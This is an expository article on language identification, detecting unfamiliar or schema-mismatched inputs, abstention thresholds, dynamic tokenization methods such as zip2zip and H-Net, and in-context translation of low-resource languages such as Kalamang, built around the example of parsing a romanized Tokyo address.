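A language identifier is a program that labels the language of a text. A company could use one to route Japanese addresses to a different parser. But most identifiers pick a label from a fixed list and have no option for a language that isn't on it.

In *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), researchers collected web pages that their identifier had labeled as Uyghur, and most were in Kazakh or Kyrgyz written in Arabic script. The identifier's training data included both languages, but only in Cyrillic. The paper calls a language like this an "out-of-model cousin", meaning an unsupported relative of a supported language.

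The problem persists in newer identifiers. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues report in *OpenLID-v3* (2026) that half the text labeled Bosnian in HPLT 3.0, a large web collection, was Serbian in Latin script. OpenLID-v2, which labeled the text, supported Serbian only in Cyrillic. The researchers also describe "trash bin" languages, labels that an identifier wrongly gives to text in many unsupported languages, computer code and garbled characters. In HPLT 3.0, the main one was Ligurian, a regional language of Italy.

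*What Language is This?* (2026) suggests one way that trash bins can form. It presents an identifier that learns how common each token is in each language and picks the language under which a text is most probable. When a language had fewer than 18,000 training samples, its token estimates stayed close to their starting values. Those estimates gave moderate probability to text in many languages, so the identifier mislabeled text from other languages as this one. OpenLID works differently, so this may not explain the Ligurian case.

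Language identifiers also rely heavily on script. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) tested four widely used systems on Russian, Bulgarian, Macedonian, Serbian and Ukrainian text converted from Cyrillic to Latin letters. Each system always outputs exactly one label. Three of them, including GlotLID and OpenLID, scored zero on every conversion tested, although they had been almost perfect on the original text. All four scored zero on Kazakh in Arabic script. A romanized Japanese address could cause the same kind of failure.

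Addresses are hard for language identifiers even in a supported language, because they are short and consist mostly of names. Fedorova and colleagues found that names were a common source of errors. One identifier labeled a whole Serbian sentence Slovenian, apparently because it took the ordinary word "Tome" for a Slovenian first name. Text that mixes languages is even harder. In *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), most identifiers scored near zero when they had to name both languages in a text, often because they detected only the dominant one, such as English.

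Covering more languages helps, but accuracy remains uneven. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identifiers on web text in 109 languages, labeled by volunteers. Its F1 scores combine how many of a language's texts a system finds with how often its labels are right. GlotLID scored 60.4 out of 100 over all the languages and 68.6 over the 96 it supports. CLD2, an older system, scored 49.5 overall but 79.3 over the 68 it supports. CLD2 is therefore more reliable on its supported languages but worse for people who write in the other 41.

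General language models still identify less common languages less accurately than dedicated identifiers such as GlotLID. On a mix of test sets, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID in 76 common languages (91.8 against 93.5) but scored much lower across 1,351 languages (70.3 against 90.0). Part of that gap probably comes from Bible translations, which appear in both GlotLID's training data and the tests. In *AfroScope*, Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026) tested 640 African languages. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.4, GlotLID 69.1, and an identifier they trained for these languages 97.7. Their test data came from the same collection as their training data, which favors their identifier. Newer language models may do better.

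Extra training can't cover every unsupported language that is closely related to a supported one. *Anuvani-LID* (2026), a speech identifier for Indian English and India's 22 scheduled languages, rejected unrelated languages more easily than close relatives such as Chhattisgarhi.

Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, argue that language identifiers should make more use of context. By Bayes' rule, the best label for a text X is the language ℓ with the highest value of P(X | ℓ) P(ℓ), where P(ℓ) is how common the language is. If P(ℓ) is 0.40 for English and 0.000001 for a rare language, a text that is 100 times as probable under the rare language still gets a value 4,000 times higher for English.

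If a language isn't on a system's list of languages, the system effectively assigns it zero probability, whatever the input. Dent and colleagues typed a sentence of Louisiana Creole into Google Translate, which doesn't support the language. It labeled the sentence Bambara, a language of Mali, and produced a nonsensical translation.

The probability of a language, P(ℓ), depends on context. Louisiana Creole is extremely rare on the web but common in online groups dedicated to it. Similarly, a customer's choice of Japan as the delivery country is much better evidence than anything an identifier could extract from "2-21-1 Shibuya". Older identifiers such as CLD2 can accept hints like a web address or an expected language, but many newer ones can't easily do so.

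### Ordinary inputs that the schema can't express

Even perfect language identification wouldn't reveal that the company's schema has no field for a chōme. *Identifying Domain Adjacent Instances for Semantic Parsers* (Ferguson, Christensen and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to state this problem formally. A semantic parser converts a sentence into a command that software can carry out. The paper's example is an airline's parser that can buy, change and cancel flights but can't change seats. When a customer types "Change my seat to 23A", the parser may convert it into a command to change the flight.

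An input is domain-adjacent when its topic and most of its words are familiar but no command in the schema has the right meaning. Whether an input is domain-adjacent depends only on the schema, so more training data can't fix the problem and may make it harder to detect. If a parser were trained on a million Japanese addresses, 2丁目 would look normal to a novelty detector, but the schema would still have no field for it.

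Ferguson and colleagues detected unfamiliar inputs by giving more weight to surprising words. Their program predicts each word's vector from its neighbors, then measures how closely the predicted and actual vectors point the same way (their cosine similarity). The word's weight is 1 minus that similarity. The program averages the sentence's word vectors using these weights and measures the distance from the result to the most similar training sentences. In "Upgrade my flight to SFO with my miles", "upgrade" should get a much higher weight than "flight".

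They tested the method on questions about eight subjects, including recipes, restaurants and housing. For each subject, they removed one or two concepts, such as a recipe's preparation time, from the schema and the training data. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The parser's confidence averaged 0.67, while the new method averaged 0.82 and was the best of six detectors on five of the eight subjects.

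The results ranged from 0.98 for publications to 0.55 for a database of people's jobs and education. The jobs database's schema still had employment start dates but no longer had end dates, and people ask about both in almost the same words. Block numbers and chōme numbers also look alike, so the method might not help much with the romanized Tokyo address.

Ferguson and colleagues also measured the parser's accuracy when 20% of the test questions were domain-adjacent, for which the correct response was to return nothing. Averaged over the eight subjects, accuracy was 47% with no detector, 54% with their detector and 67% with perfect detection. In the jobs and education database, the detector reduced accuracy slightly because it rejected questions that the parser would have answered correctly.

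These experiments used small models from 2018, but a current language model could probably explain how a seat change differs from a flight change. It can act on that difference only if the developers let it report that no field fits. Otherwise, the company has to rely on checking the parsed fields.

### Signals inside the model for unknown names

A language model's internal vectors can indicate whether it has learned about a particular person or place. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an internal vector into a few active features from a large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space.

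Researchers asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other across all four types. The features that best separated the groups were in the model's middle layers. In the smaller Gemma, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and another was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented movie title "20 Angry Men".

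To find out whether these features affect the model's behavior, Ferrando and colleagues changed them directly. They added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the model's vector x while it processed a question:

x_new = x + αd

On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller chat model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature.

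The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also very large, about twice the length of the model's normal vector, so they are clearer evidence that the features can control refusal than of how much the features matter in ordinary use. However, the "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it, which makes a role in ordinary use more plausible.

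Later work makes it less likely that a single feature could be used to detect every invented answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 features and found one that helped to produce the opening words of a refusal, but no equivalent for wrong answers. The features most associated with errors reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. The search may have missed features that appeared during instruction tuning, because the autoencoder used to identify features came from the base model, while the experiments used the instruction-tuned version.

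That paper also discusses a 2025 account in which the model declines to answer by default and features for recognized names suppress the refusal. On this account, a model invents facts when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model hasn't learned the relevant facts. This would fit with the missing error feature, since the model would produce wrong answers in much the same way as right ones.

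These features would be at best a partial signal for an address parser. They indicate whether a model can recall facts about a place, but a parser can often label an obscure village correctly from its position in the address and the characters around it. A detector based on them could raise many false alarms on rural Japanese addresses, and it might accept the Tokyo address because Shibuya is famous.

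### Thresholds and abstention

Once a company has a score, it has to choose a threshold and decide what to do with flagged inputs. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) distinguishes three errors: accepting an unknown input, rejecting a known one, and accepting a known one but mislabeling it. A stricter threshold reduces the first error and increases the second.

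*CAPTA* (2026) measured the trade-off between detecting unknown inputs and correctly identifying known ones, using a system that identifies which language model is running an AI agent. With 20 known models and a threshold meant to reject 1% of known inputs, the system detected 79.7% of unknown inputs, and its accuracy on known models was 98.6%. Raising the target rejection rate to 5% increased detection to 89.9% but lowered accuracy to 94.7%. At 10%, detection was 94.5% and accuracy was 89.8%.

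These detection rates sound high, but they can be misleading when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose the company receives 10,000 addresses, of which 1% are novel. A detector that catches 90% of novel addresses and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones flags 90 of the 100 novel addresses and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The probability that an alert is right is:

P(novel | alert) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

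About 85% of the alerts are therefore false alarms. A detector that matched AP-OOD's average result on summarization, which is excellent by the field's standards, would raise the share of correct alerts only to 16%, because the usual test threshold also flags 5% of familiar inputs. If 10% of the addresses were novel, 67% of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

The imbalance can be far greater on the web. Dent and colleagues repeat an example in which an identifier searches 100 billion documents for 10,000 in a rare language. It finds 9,900 of them, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it also wrongly flags about 10 million documents in other languages.

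When a detector flags an address, the system can abstain and send it to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs the system still answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage = answered / all inputs
selective error = wrong answers / answered

Plotting these two numbers against each other for every possible threshold gives an error-coverage curve. The table shows four points on such a curve for the 10,000 addresses. The calculation uses CAPTA's detection rates, rounded, and assumes that the parser gets every novel address wrong and that its error rate on familiar addresses is 2%, whether or not the detector flags them.

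| False-alarm rate | Addresses sent to a person | Alerts that are right | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | – | 100% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 179 | 45% | 98.2% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 585 | 15% | 94.2% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 1,085 | 9% | 89.2% | 2.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 179 addresses. The remaining errors are mainly ordinary mistakes on familiar addresses, which a novelty detector isn't designed to find. A score that also predicted those mistakes would make the curve fall further.

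A system can also abstain when two models disagree about an input. Fedorova and colleagues accepted a language label only when OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed, which gave the lowest false-positive rates on three general tests. In parliamentary speeches, requiring agreement raised the share of Serbian labels that were correct from 95% to 98%, but cut the share of Serbian texts found from 54% to 29%. On a set of Twitter accounts in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the two models never agreed, so the combination labeled none of them.

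The best threshold depends on what errors cost. Suppose a person charges $1 to check an address and always gets it right. If a wrong parse costs the company $20, the 1% false-alarm rate is the cheapest option in the table, at about $4,500 in total. If a wrong parse costs $100, the 10% rate is cheapest, at about $19,400, even though 91% of its alerts are false alarms.

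## Token vocabularies built while the model runs

A fixed tokenizer splits a long string such as 東京都渋谷区 the same way no matter how often it appears in a document. Several newer methods instead form longer units from the text the system is processing. Some add temporary tokens to the base vocabulary, while others drop the vocabulary and group bytes as the text comes in.

### Lempel-Ziv-Welch compression on tokens

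*zip2zip* (Geng, Ranchin and colleagues, 2025) builds its temporary tokens with Lempel-Ziv-Welch (LZW), a 1984 compression algorithm best known for its use in GIF images. LZW builds a dictionary of strings as it reads and replaces later copies of those strings with dictionary entries. In zip2zip, the strings are sequences of base tokens.

The dictionary starts with all the base tokens. At each step, the compressor outputs the longest entry that matches the upcoming text. It then adds a new entry, made of that match plus the token after it. For the text ABABCBAC, with A, B and C as base tokens, the steps are:

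| Step | Output | Next token | Dictionary after the step (besides A, B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | AB |
| 2 | B | A | AB, BA |
| 3 | AB | C | AB, BA, ABC |
| 4 | C | B | AB, BA, ABC, CB |
| 5 | BA | C | AB, BA, ABC, CB, BAC |
| 6 | C | none | AB, BA, ABC, CB, BAC |

The eight tokens A, B, A, B, C, B, A, C become six, which are A, B, AB, C, BA, C. The merged tokens AB and BA are called hypertokens. A decoder can rebuild the dictionary from the compressed text, so the dictionary doesn't have to be sent with it. Each new entry is the previous item in the compressed text plus the first token of the current item.

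LZW can shorten a string only after that string has appeared once, so it barely shortens a single address. Suppose the tokenizer has one token for each character of 東京都渋谷区渋谷2丁目21-1. The only repeated pair is 渋谷, and merging its second copy reduces the address from 15 tokens to 14. If the next address in the same document begins with 東京都渋谷区, those six characters become the three tokens 東京, 都渋 and 谷区.

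These merges ignore the boundaries between names. The token 都渋 joins the end of "Tokyo" to the start of "Shibuya", so a parser that must put the two names in different fields receives a token that belongs partly to each. The dictionary also now contains 京都 (Kyoto), because those two characters happen to be adjacent in 東京都.

### How zip2zip gives a hypertoken a vector

The model has no embedding for a hypertoken, so zip2zip computes one with a hyper-encoder, a small network that takes the embeddings of the base tokens inside it:

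v(z) = f(e(x₁), e(x₂), …, e(x_K))

Here z is the hypertoken, x₁ to x_K are its base tokens, and e gives a base token's embedding. The model can also output hypertokens. A hyper-encoder computes an output vector v_out(z), and the score for z as the next token is h · v_out(z), where h is the model's final vector at that point in the text. The model selects each token from the base tokens and the hypertokens currently in the dictionary, so one selection can produce several base tokens.

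To convert an existing model, the researchers compress ordinary training text with LZW and train the model to predict the next token of the compressed version. They keep the original weights fixed and train only the hyper-encoder and a small set of weights added through a technique called LoRA. This takes about ten hours on one graphics card. Because the hyper-encoder learns a general way to combine embeddings, the model can use hypertokens that never appeared in its training.

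zip2zip reduced the number of input and output tokens by 15% to 40%. Geng, Gentilini and colleagues (2026), in *ZIP2ZIP++*, later measured its savings on several types of text with Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. It used 17% fewer tokens for Wikipedia articles and 35% fewer for its own answers to math problems, but only 7% fewer for short multiple-choice questions.

Repeated formatting seems to affect compression more than subject does. With the improved system, a training collection full of chat templates and mathematical markup shrank by 31%, while a collection of web pages, code and math shrank by 24%. A customer list in which every line begins with the same prefecture and ward should therefore compress well.

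Hypertokens also have a maximum length, which was four base tokens in these experiments. The limit hardly matters in ordinary text, since raising it from three to four changed compression on Wikipedia articles by only 0.22%. It would matter more for a list of Shibuya addresses, where the six-character opening could never become a single token.

### What went wrong, and the repairs in zip2zip++

Compression made the model much worse at some tasks. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.75 without compression and 0.36 with zip2zip. Geng and colleagues identified four main faults and fixed them in a new version, zip2zip++, in October 2026.

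**Merged digits** hurt performance the most. LZW can merge the digits of 21 with each other or with a neighboring hyphen, depending on the earlier text, so the same number can reach the model in several forms. zip2zip++ never merges digits or the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer. This change alone raised the GSM8K score from 0.36 to 0.61.

Digits have to stay separate during training as well as in use. When the researchers exempted them only after training, the score rose to only 0.46. The original zip2zip model scored 0.48 even on uncompressed text, far below a model given the same training on uncompressed text, so most of the damage was in the weights. Exempting mathematical operators and LaTeX commands as well added only half a point out of 100.

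The exemption covers only ASCII digits (0 to 9), but Japanese addresses can also have full-width digits (２１) or numbers written as characters (二丁目). Numbers in these forms could still merge with the text around them unless the company extended the exemption to them.

The model uses position numbers to determine how far apart tokens are, but zip2zip numbered the compressed tokens consecutively, which made some distances too short. In the compressed sequence A, B, AB, C, BA, C, the two Cs are at positions 3 and 5, although they are three tokens apart in the original text. zip2zip++ gives each hypertoken the position of its last base token, so the positions become 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and the Cs are again three apart. This change raised the GSM8K score by 2.7 points.

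A single hyper-encoder had to produce both input and output vectors, and the two jobs were incompatible. When writing, the model may have to choose between hypertokens such as AB, ABC and ABCD, which all start the same way. Training pushes the output vectors of such candidates together, but an input vector has to represent the whole hypertoken, including its end.

zip2zip++ uses a separate encoder for each job. To check the explanation, the researchers computed vectors for parts of the phrase "It is a dog". On the input side, the whole phrase was closer to "is a dog" (a cosine similarity of 0.71) than to "It is" (0.48). On the output side, phrases that began with "It" had similarities of at least 0.88 to each other, but only 0.21 to 0.44 to phrases that left it out. Going back to a shared encoder in the finished system lowered the GSM8K score by 9.1 points.

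Missed merges could corrupt the dictionary. An ordinary compressor always takes the longest match, but a language model chooses tokens by probability and may write A, B when AB is already in the dictionary. A standard LZW decoder adds an entry after every token except the first. If it receives ABABC as A, B, A, B, C, it adds AB, BA, a second AB, and BC. With correct merging, the third entry would have been ABC, so the dictionaries no longer match and later text can come out garbled. The zip2zip++ decoder checks whether an entry already exists. If it does, the decoder holds the string and extends it with the next token, which gives AB, BA and ABC.

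Perplexity also rises when the same text can be written in several ways, because the measure normally counts only one of them. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity per word was 11.5 without compression, 16.8 for zip2zip and 14.9 for zip2zip++. Adding up the probabilities of all the valid ways to write each hypertoken reduced the zip2zip++ figure to 13.6, so part of its increase over the uncompressed model came from the scoring.

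zip2zip's hypertoken vectors also started out about 54 times as long as ordinary embeddings, which disrupted early training. In zip2zip++, a hypertoken starts with the embedding of its first base token, and the encoder learns a correction to it. With this change, the GSM8K score rose by another 2.8 points, to 0.68.

### What compression still costs

The table gives results for Phi-3.5-mini. The uncompressed model was trained on the same data and for the same number of steps as the compressed versions, except that the compressed versions skipped some highly repetitive text.

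| Test | Uncompressed | zip2zip | zip2zip++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens (finding information in long text) | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

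Most of the loss on GSM8K is gone, but coding remains far behind. The coding score rose from 0.26 to 0.32, which could easily be chance, and in a 14-billion-parameter model it fell from 0.36 to 0.31, which could also be chance. Instruction following didn't improve at either size.

Compressed models also had trouble with exact formats. When GSM8K answers counted only if they followed the required template, the scores were 0.37 without compression, 0.04 with zip2zip and 0.22 with zip2zip++. The researchers treat the drop as a formatting problem and leave it out of their main results. It would be a serious fault in an address parser, because the software that receives the output expects exact field names and punctuation.

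The long-text results weaken one of the main reasons for compressing text. Hypertokens let a company fit more parsed Japanese addresses into a prompt, but the model may then be worse at finding the relevant one. None of the models had trained on long texts, so such training might fix some of the problem.

More training on compressed text doesn't reliably help. An additional 200 billion tokens improved perplexity but lowered the GSM8K score from 0.68 to 0.64. The training data excluded the roughly 6.5% of passages that shrank to less than half their length, and including them lowered GSM8K by 8.2 points. A long list of addresses from one ward may also shrink to less than half its length.

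The repairs also reduced the token savings. zip2zip++ used 14% fewer tokens than the uncompressed model for Wikipedia articles and 20% fewer for math answers. The researchers didn't measure how much time this saved, and the hyper-encoders and dictionary updates add computation at every step.

### Merging tokens across a batch

In *Retrofitting Large Language Models with Dynamic Tokenization*, Feher, Vulić and Minixhofer (2024) apply the merging step of byte-pair encoding to the text a model is about to read. Models often process several texts at once, in a batch, and their method merges the most common pairs of tokens in that batch, but never across word boundaries.

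In the paper's example, the Swahili sentence "Uboreshaji mkubwa unakuza uboreshaji zaidi" starts as 18 tokens. The first merge joins two pieces of "uboreshaji" and reduces the count to 16 because the word occurs twice. After 11 merges, each of the five words is a single token. The equivalent English sentence goes from 12 tokens to six in four merges.

A hypernetwork (a network that generates weights for another network) predicts an embedding for each merged token. The researchers tested this on XLM-R, a multilingual model that classifies text but doesn't write it, by having it decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table compares whole-word tokens with the original tokens, after training that included merged tokens.

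| Language | Change in number of tokens | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | −33.2% | −2.7 |
| Arabic | −31.4% | −3.8 |
| Turkish | −29.4% | −4.9 |
| Swahili | −28.4% | −1.9 |
| Hindi | −21.8% | −2.1 |
| Urdu | −17.5% | +1.0 |
| English | −14.7% | −1.6 |
| Average of 13 languages | −22.5% | −1.9 |

The savings are larger for most of these languages than for English, which narrows the gap in cost. But accuracy in Turkish drops by almost five points, so a company would have to check each language it cares about.

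How a system computes the new embeddings greatly affects how well it handles names. In a test of finding names in text, XLM-R had an F1 score of 78.8 with its original tokens. With whole-word tokens, it scored 56.3 when each new embedding was the average of its pieces' embeddings, and 74.6 when a hypernetwork produced the embeddings. Training on merged tokens raised the hypernetwork score to 77.0. Averaging loses the order of the pieces, which may be one reason for the low score.

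The method also works when a text-generating model processes a prompt. With Mistral 7B, it reduced the number of tokens in the questions of a multilingual knowledge test by about 17%, with little loss of accuracy. With whole-word tokens, the computation for French questions fell by about a third, and the hypernetwork accounted for only 2.4% of the total.

Writing merged tokens is harder because a model has to assign a probability to every token it could write, which is impossible with an unlimited vocabulary. zip2zip avoids this problem because its dictionary contains only strings from the current text. Feher and colleagues instead tried a fixed vocabulary of a million tokens, which lowered accuracy on the English knowledge test by 5.9%.

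When merges are computed across a batch, they depend on all the texts in it, so a deployed system could split the same address into different tokens depending on which other customers' addresses are in the batch. An operator could avoid this by merging within each request, but a single short address contains few repeated pairs to merge.

### Models that group bytes as they read

A byte-level model can process text in any script without a tokenizer, but byte sequences are long and so require a lot of computation. The Byte Latent Transformer (2024) reduces this computation by grouping bytes. A separate small model predicts each next byte, and a new group begins where the prediction is uncertain, so predictable stretches of text end up in long groups.

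Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, developed H-Net, which learns the boundaries together with the rest of the model. A small encoder first computes a vector for each byte. The model then scores each position t as a possible boundary:

p_t = ½ (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1}))

Here learned weights produce q_t from the current byte's vector and k_{t−1} from the previous byte's. If the two point in similar directions, the score is close to 0 and the bytes stay together. A score of at least 0.5 starts a new group. The large main network processes only one vector per group, and a decoder turns the results back into predictions for individual bytes.

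H-Net's groups averaged 4.5 to 5 bytes, about the same as ordinary BPE tokens. H-Net did particularly well in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. On a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, it scored 66.3, compared with 59.9 for a model with a BPE tokenizer. The result is encouraging for text whose word boundaries are hard to find, but these models had already seen Chinese in training.

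H-Net also handled distorted text much better than the BPE model on a sentence-completion test, even though it had trained on English without added noise. This is probably because a typo changes only a few bytes but can change most of the tokens in a word. The toy tokenizer from earlier splits "lowest" into "low" and "est", but it splits the misspelling "lowset" into "low", "s", "e" and "t". A misspelled street name could cause the same problem for a parser.

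The main drawback is the amount of training. Developers can start from an existing model, and Hwang and colleagues also built an H-Net whose main network came from a pretrained Llama model. But the new encoder and decoder still needed nearly 200 billion bytes of text to learn to group bytes. Converting a model to zip2zip can take as few as 100 million tokens.

### Choosing from a fixed vocabulary

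*VocabTailor* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapts the vocabulary without creating new tokens, to save memory on small devices. In a model with a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the input embeddings and the output layer can take up more than 20% of the memory.

VocabTailor keeps the full tokenizer and all the input embeddings, but moves the embeddings out of the graphics card's memory. For each request, it loads only the part of the output layer that covers tokens in the input, plus a short list of tokens that the task usually needs. This works because outputs often reuse tokens from their inputs. In the summarization data, about 62% of the tokens in a summary also occurred in the article.

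In code completion, VocabTailor kept 11% of the output vocabulary and scored 53.9%, close to the full model's 54.1%. An older method that permanently removed rare tokens from the tokenizer as well scored only 8.1%. VocabTailor scored 36.1% when it used only the tokens from the input, so the task list is necessary for code. Results for English-to-Italian translation were mixed, with one standard measure falling from 24.3 to 21.1 and another rising from 73.9 to 75.5.

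The results for extracting answers from a passage are the most relevant to address parsing. When the model could write only the tokens in its input, an average of 105, its F1 score rose from 38.4 to 62.7. The restriction probably stopped it from adding words that weren't in the passage. A similar restriction could help an address parser copy place names exactly, as long as the list of allowed tokens included the field names and punctuation.

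Because VocabTailor selects tokens for each request, a company with mostly Western addresses could keep a task list without Japanese characters. When the Tokyo address arrived, VocabTailor would add the characters the parser needed to copy. But the parser could convert 渋谷 to "Shibuya" only if it also had the tokens for the Latin spelling.

Peak memory fell by 22% to 23%, but on a small Jetson computer the time before the first token of each answer rose from 4.4 to 20.6 milliseconds. Later tokens were slightly faster.

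### Unfamiliar scripts and new words

LZW should be particularly useful when a tokenizer has to encode a script as raw bytes. It can merge two of the three bytes of 渋 on the character's second appearance and all three on the third. Odia text might shrink even faster, because every Odia character starts with one of only two byte pairs.

It is unclear whether a model would read Odia better as a result. Geng and colleagues measured perplexity on mostly English text, and the 13 languages in the hypernetwork experiments were all in XLM-R's training data. All 13 are normally written with spaces, so those experiments are also weak evidence about Japanese, which is not.

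A shorter sequence doesn't supply the meaning of a new word. If an obscure village name appears 50 times in a document, zip2zip can turn it into a hypertoken, but it computes the vector from the embeddings of the name's pieces, which contain nothing about where the village is. Repetition alone reduces the computation needed to process the name without adding any information about it.

*Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026) proposes learning a single input vector to replace a recurring string, so that a model with fixed weights makes nearly the same predictions as it would after reading the whole string. If the model would have mistaken a village name for a surname, a vector that matched those predictions perfectly would preserve the mistake.

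The model can still use information about the village from the surrounding text. If the prompt identifies the name as a village in Nanao, self-attention can connect that fact to later mentions, whether the name is one token or six. A stored glossary could supply the same fact in later sessions, after the temporary dictionary is gone.

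## Translating an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt

A prompt can include a note that an obscure name belongs to a village. Researchers have extended this idea to whole languages. They choose an unseen language, meaning one with almost no text in the model's training data, and put a dictionary, some translated sentences or a grammar book in the prompt. The model has to work out each translation from that material, a process called in-context learning.

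The approach could help many languages. More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar book, according to *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024). Most of these languages lack the large collections of translated text that ordinary translation systems need.

### How a model uses the material

Suppose a prompt contains this description of an invented language:

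- **Dictionary:** *lepa* (bird), *miru* (child), *tavo* (dog), *kem* (see), *dus* (follow)
- **Sentence pairs:** *tavo lepan kema* (the dog sees the bird), *miru tavon dusa* (the child follows the dog), *mirur tavon dusen* (the children follow the dog)
- **Grammar passage:** The object ends in -n. A plural subject ends in -r, and its verb ends in -en instead of -a.

A user asks for "The birds see the child". The correct answer is *lepar mirun kemen*.

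A real dictionary has thousands of entries, so a separate program often retrieves the relevant ones before the model starts translating. It might look up each word of the request and then search for sentence pairs that share words with it. In this example, it would pick the entries for "bird", "see" and "child", and probably the pair about the dog and the bird.

The model then has to match the words of the request to this material, which it does through self-attention. For the token it is processing, the model computes a vector q, called a query, and compares it with a vector kⱼ, called a key, for each token j that it can attend to. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight on token j is:

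wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

A high attention weight on the dictionary entry for "bird" lets information about *lepa* reach the position where the model is writing. The tokenizer will probably split *lepa* into pieces, which the model has to copy in order. Parts of the attention system called induction heads help by finding an earlier copy of the current token and raising the probability of whatever followed it, so after "le" the model is likely to write "pa".

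The model can't copy the answer's three words, because none of them appears in the prompt. The sentence pairs contain "bird" only as *lepan*, the object form. To write *lepar*, the model has to identify the birds as a plural subject and apply the rule for -r. It also has to infer from the pairs that the verb comes last, since the grammar passage doesn't include that rule.

The attention formula suggests why retrieval can matter. Suppose the right dictionary entry gets a score of 5 and every other entry gets 0. The right entry receives 88% of the attention when there are 20 others, but less than 2% when there are 8,000. A model can compensate with bigger differences between scores, so its accuracy needn't fall nearly this fast, but a shorter list still makes the match easier.

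### How chrF scores a translation

Most studies of unseen languages score translations with chrF, because few speakers are available to judge them. It counts the short character sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. Precision P is the share of the translation's sequences that occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation. Both are averages over sequences of one to six characters. The usual version gives recall more weight:

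chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

Suppose the model answers *lepan mirur kemen*. It has swapped two endings, so the sentence now means "The children see the bird". Ignoring spaces, the overlap with *lepar mirun kemen* is:

| Sequence length | Matching sequences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| 3 | 7 of 13 | 54% |
| 4 | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| 6 | 0 of 10 | 0% |

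The strings have the same length, so precision and recall are equal and the score is the average, 45 out of 100. A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and word pairs, which lowers the score to 38. The answer scores zero on exact match.

The measure can also score a good translation too low. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a model translated a Manchu sentence as "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant." The reference translation was "From there onwards beasts were plentiful." The meaning is nearly the same, but the chrF score was 24, far below the score for the invented sentence with its meaning reversed.

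Exact match would be even worse for ordinary translation, because a sentence usually has many good translations. It makes more sense for an address parser, where the postal code is either right or wrong.

### The Kalamang grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with very little written text. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues used it for a test called Machine Translation from One Book. They gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and translated sentences, and asked them to translate to and from English. The models had some success, but they did worse than a person who had learned Kalamang only from the same material.

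These results suggested that a model could learn a language from a grammar book, but not whether it learned from the book's explanations or its translated examples. The book is about 500 pages long and contains over a thousand such examples. Aycock and colleagues therefore tested the two separately with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which could process the whole book at once. They combined the original test sentences into a set of 100. The scores below are chrF++.

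| Material in the prompt | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's sentence and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Sentence pairs retrieved for each request | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

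For translation into English, adding 81,000 words of explanation to the pairs made no real difference. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the pairs alone. The Kalamang words in the explanations may explain some of that gain, because scores closely tracked the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. When the researchers laid out the pairs neatly with word-by-word grammatical notes, the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

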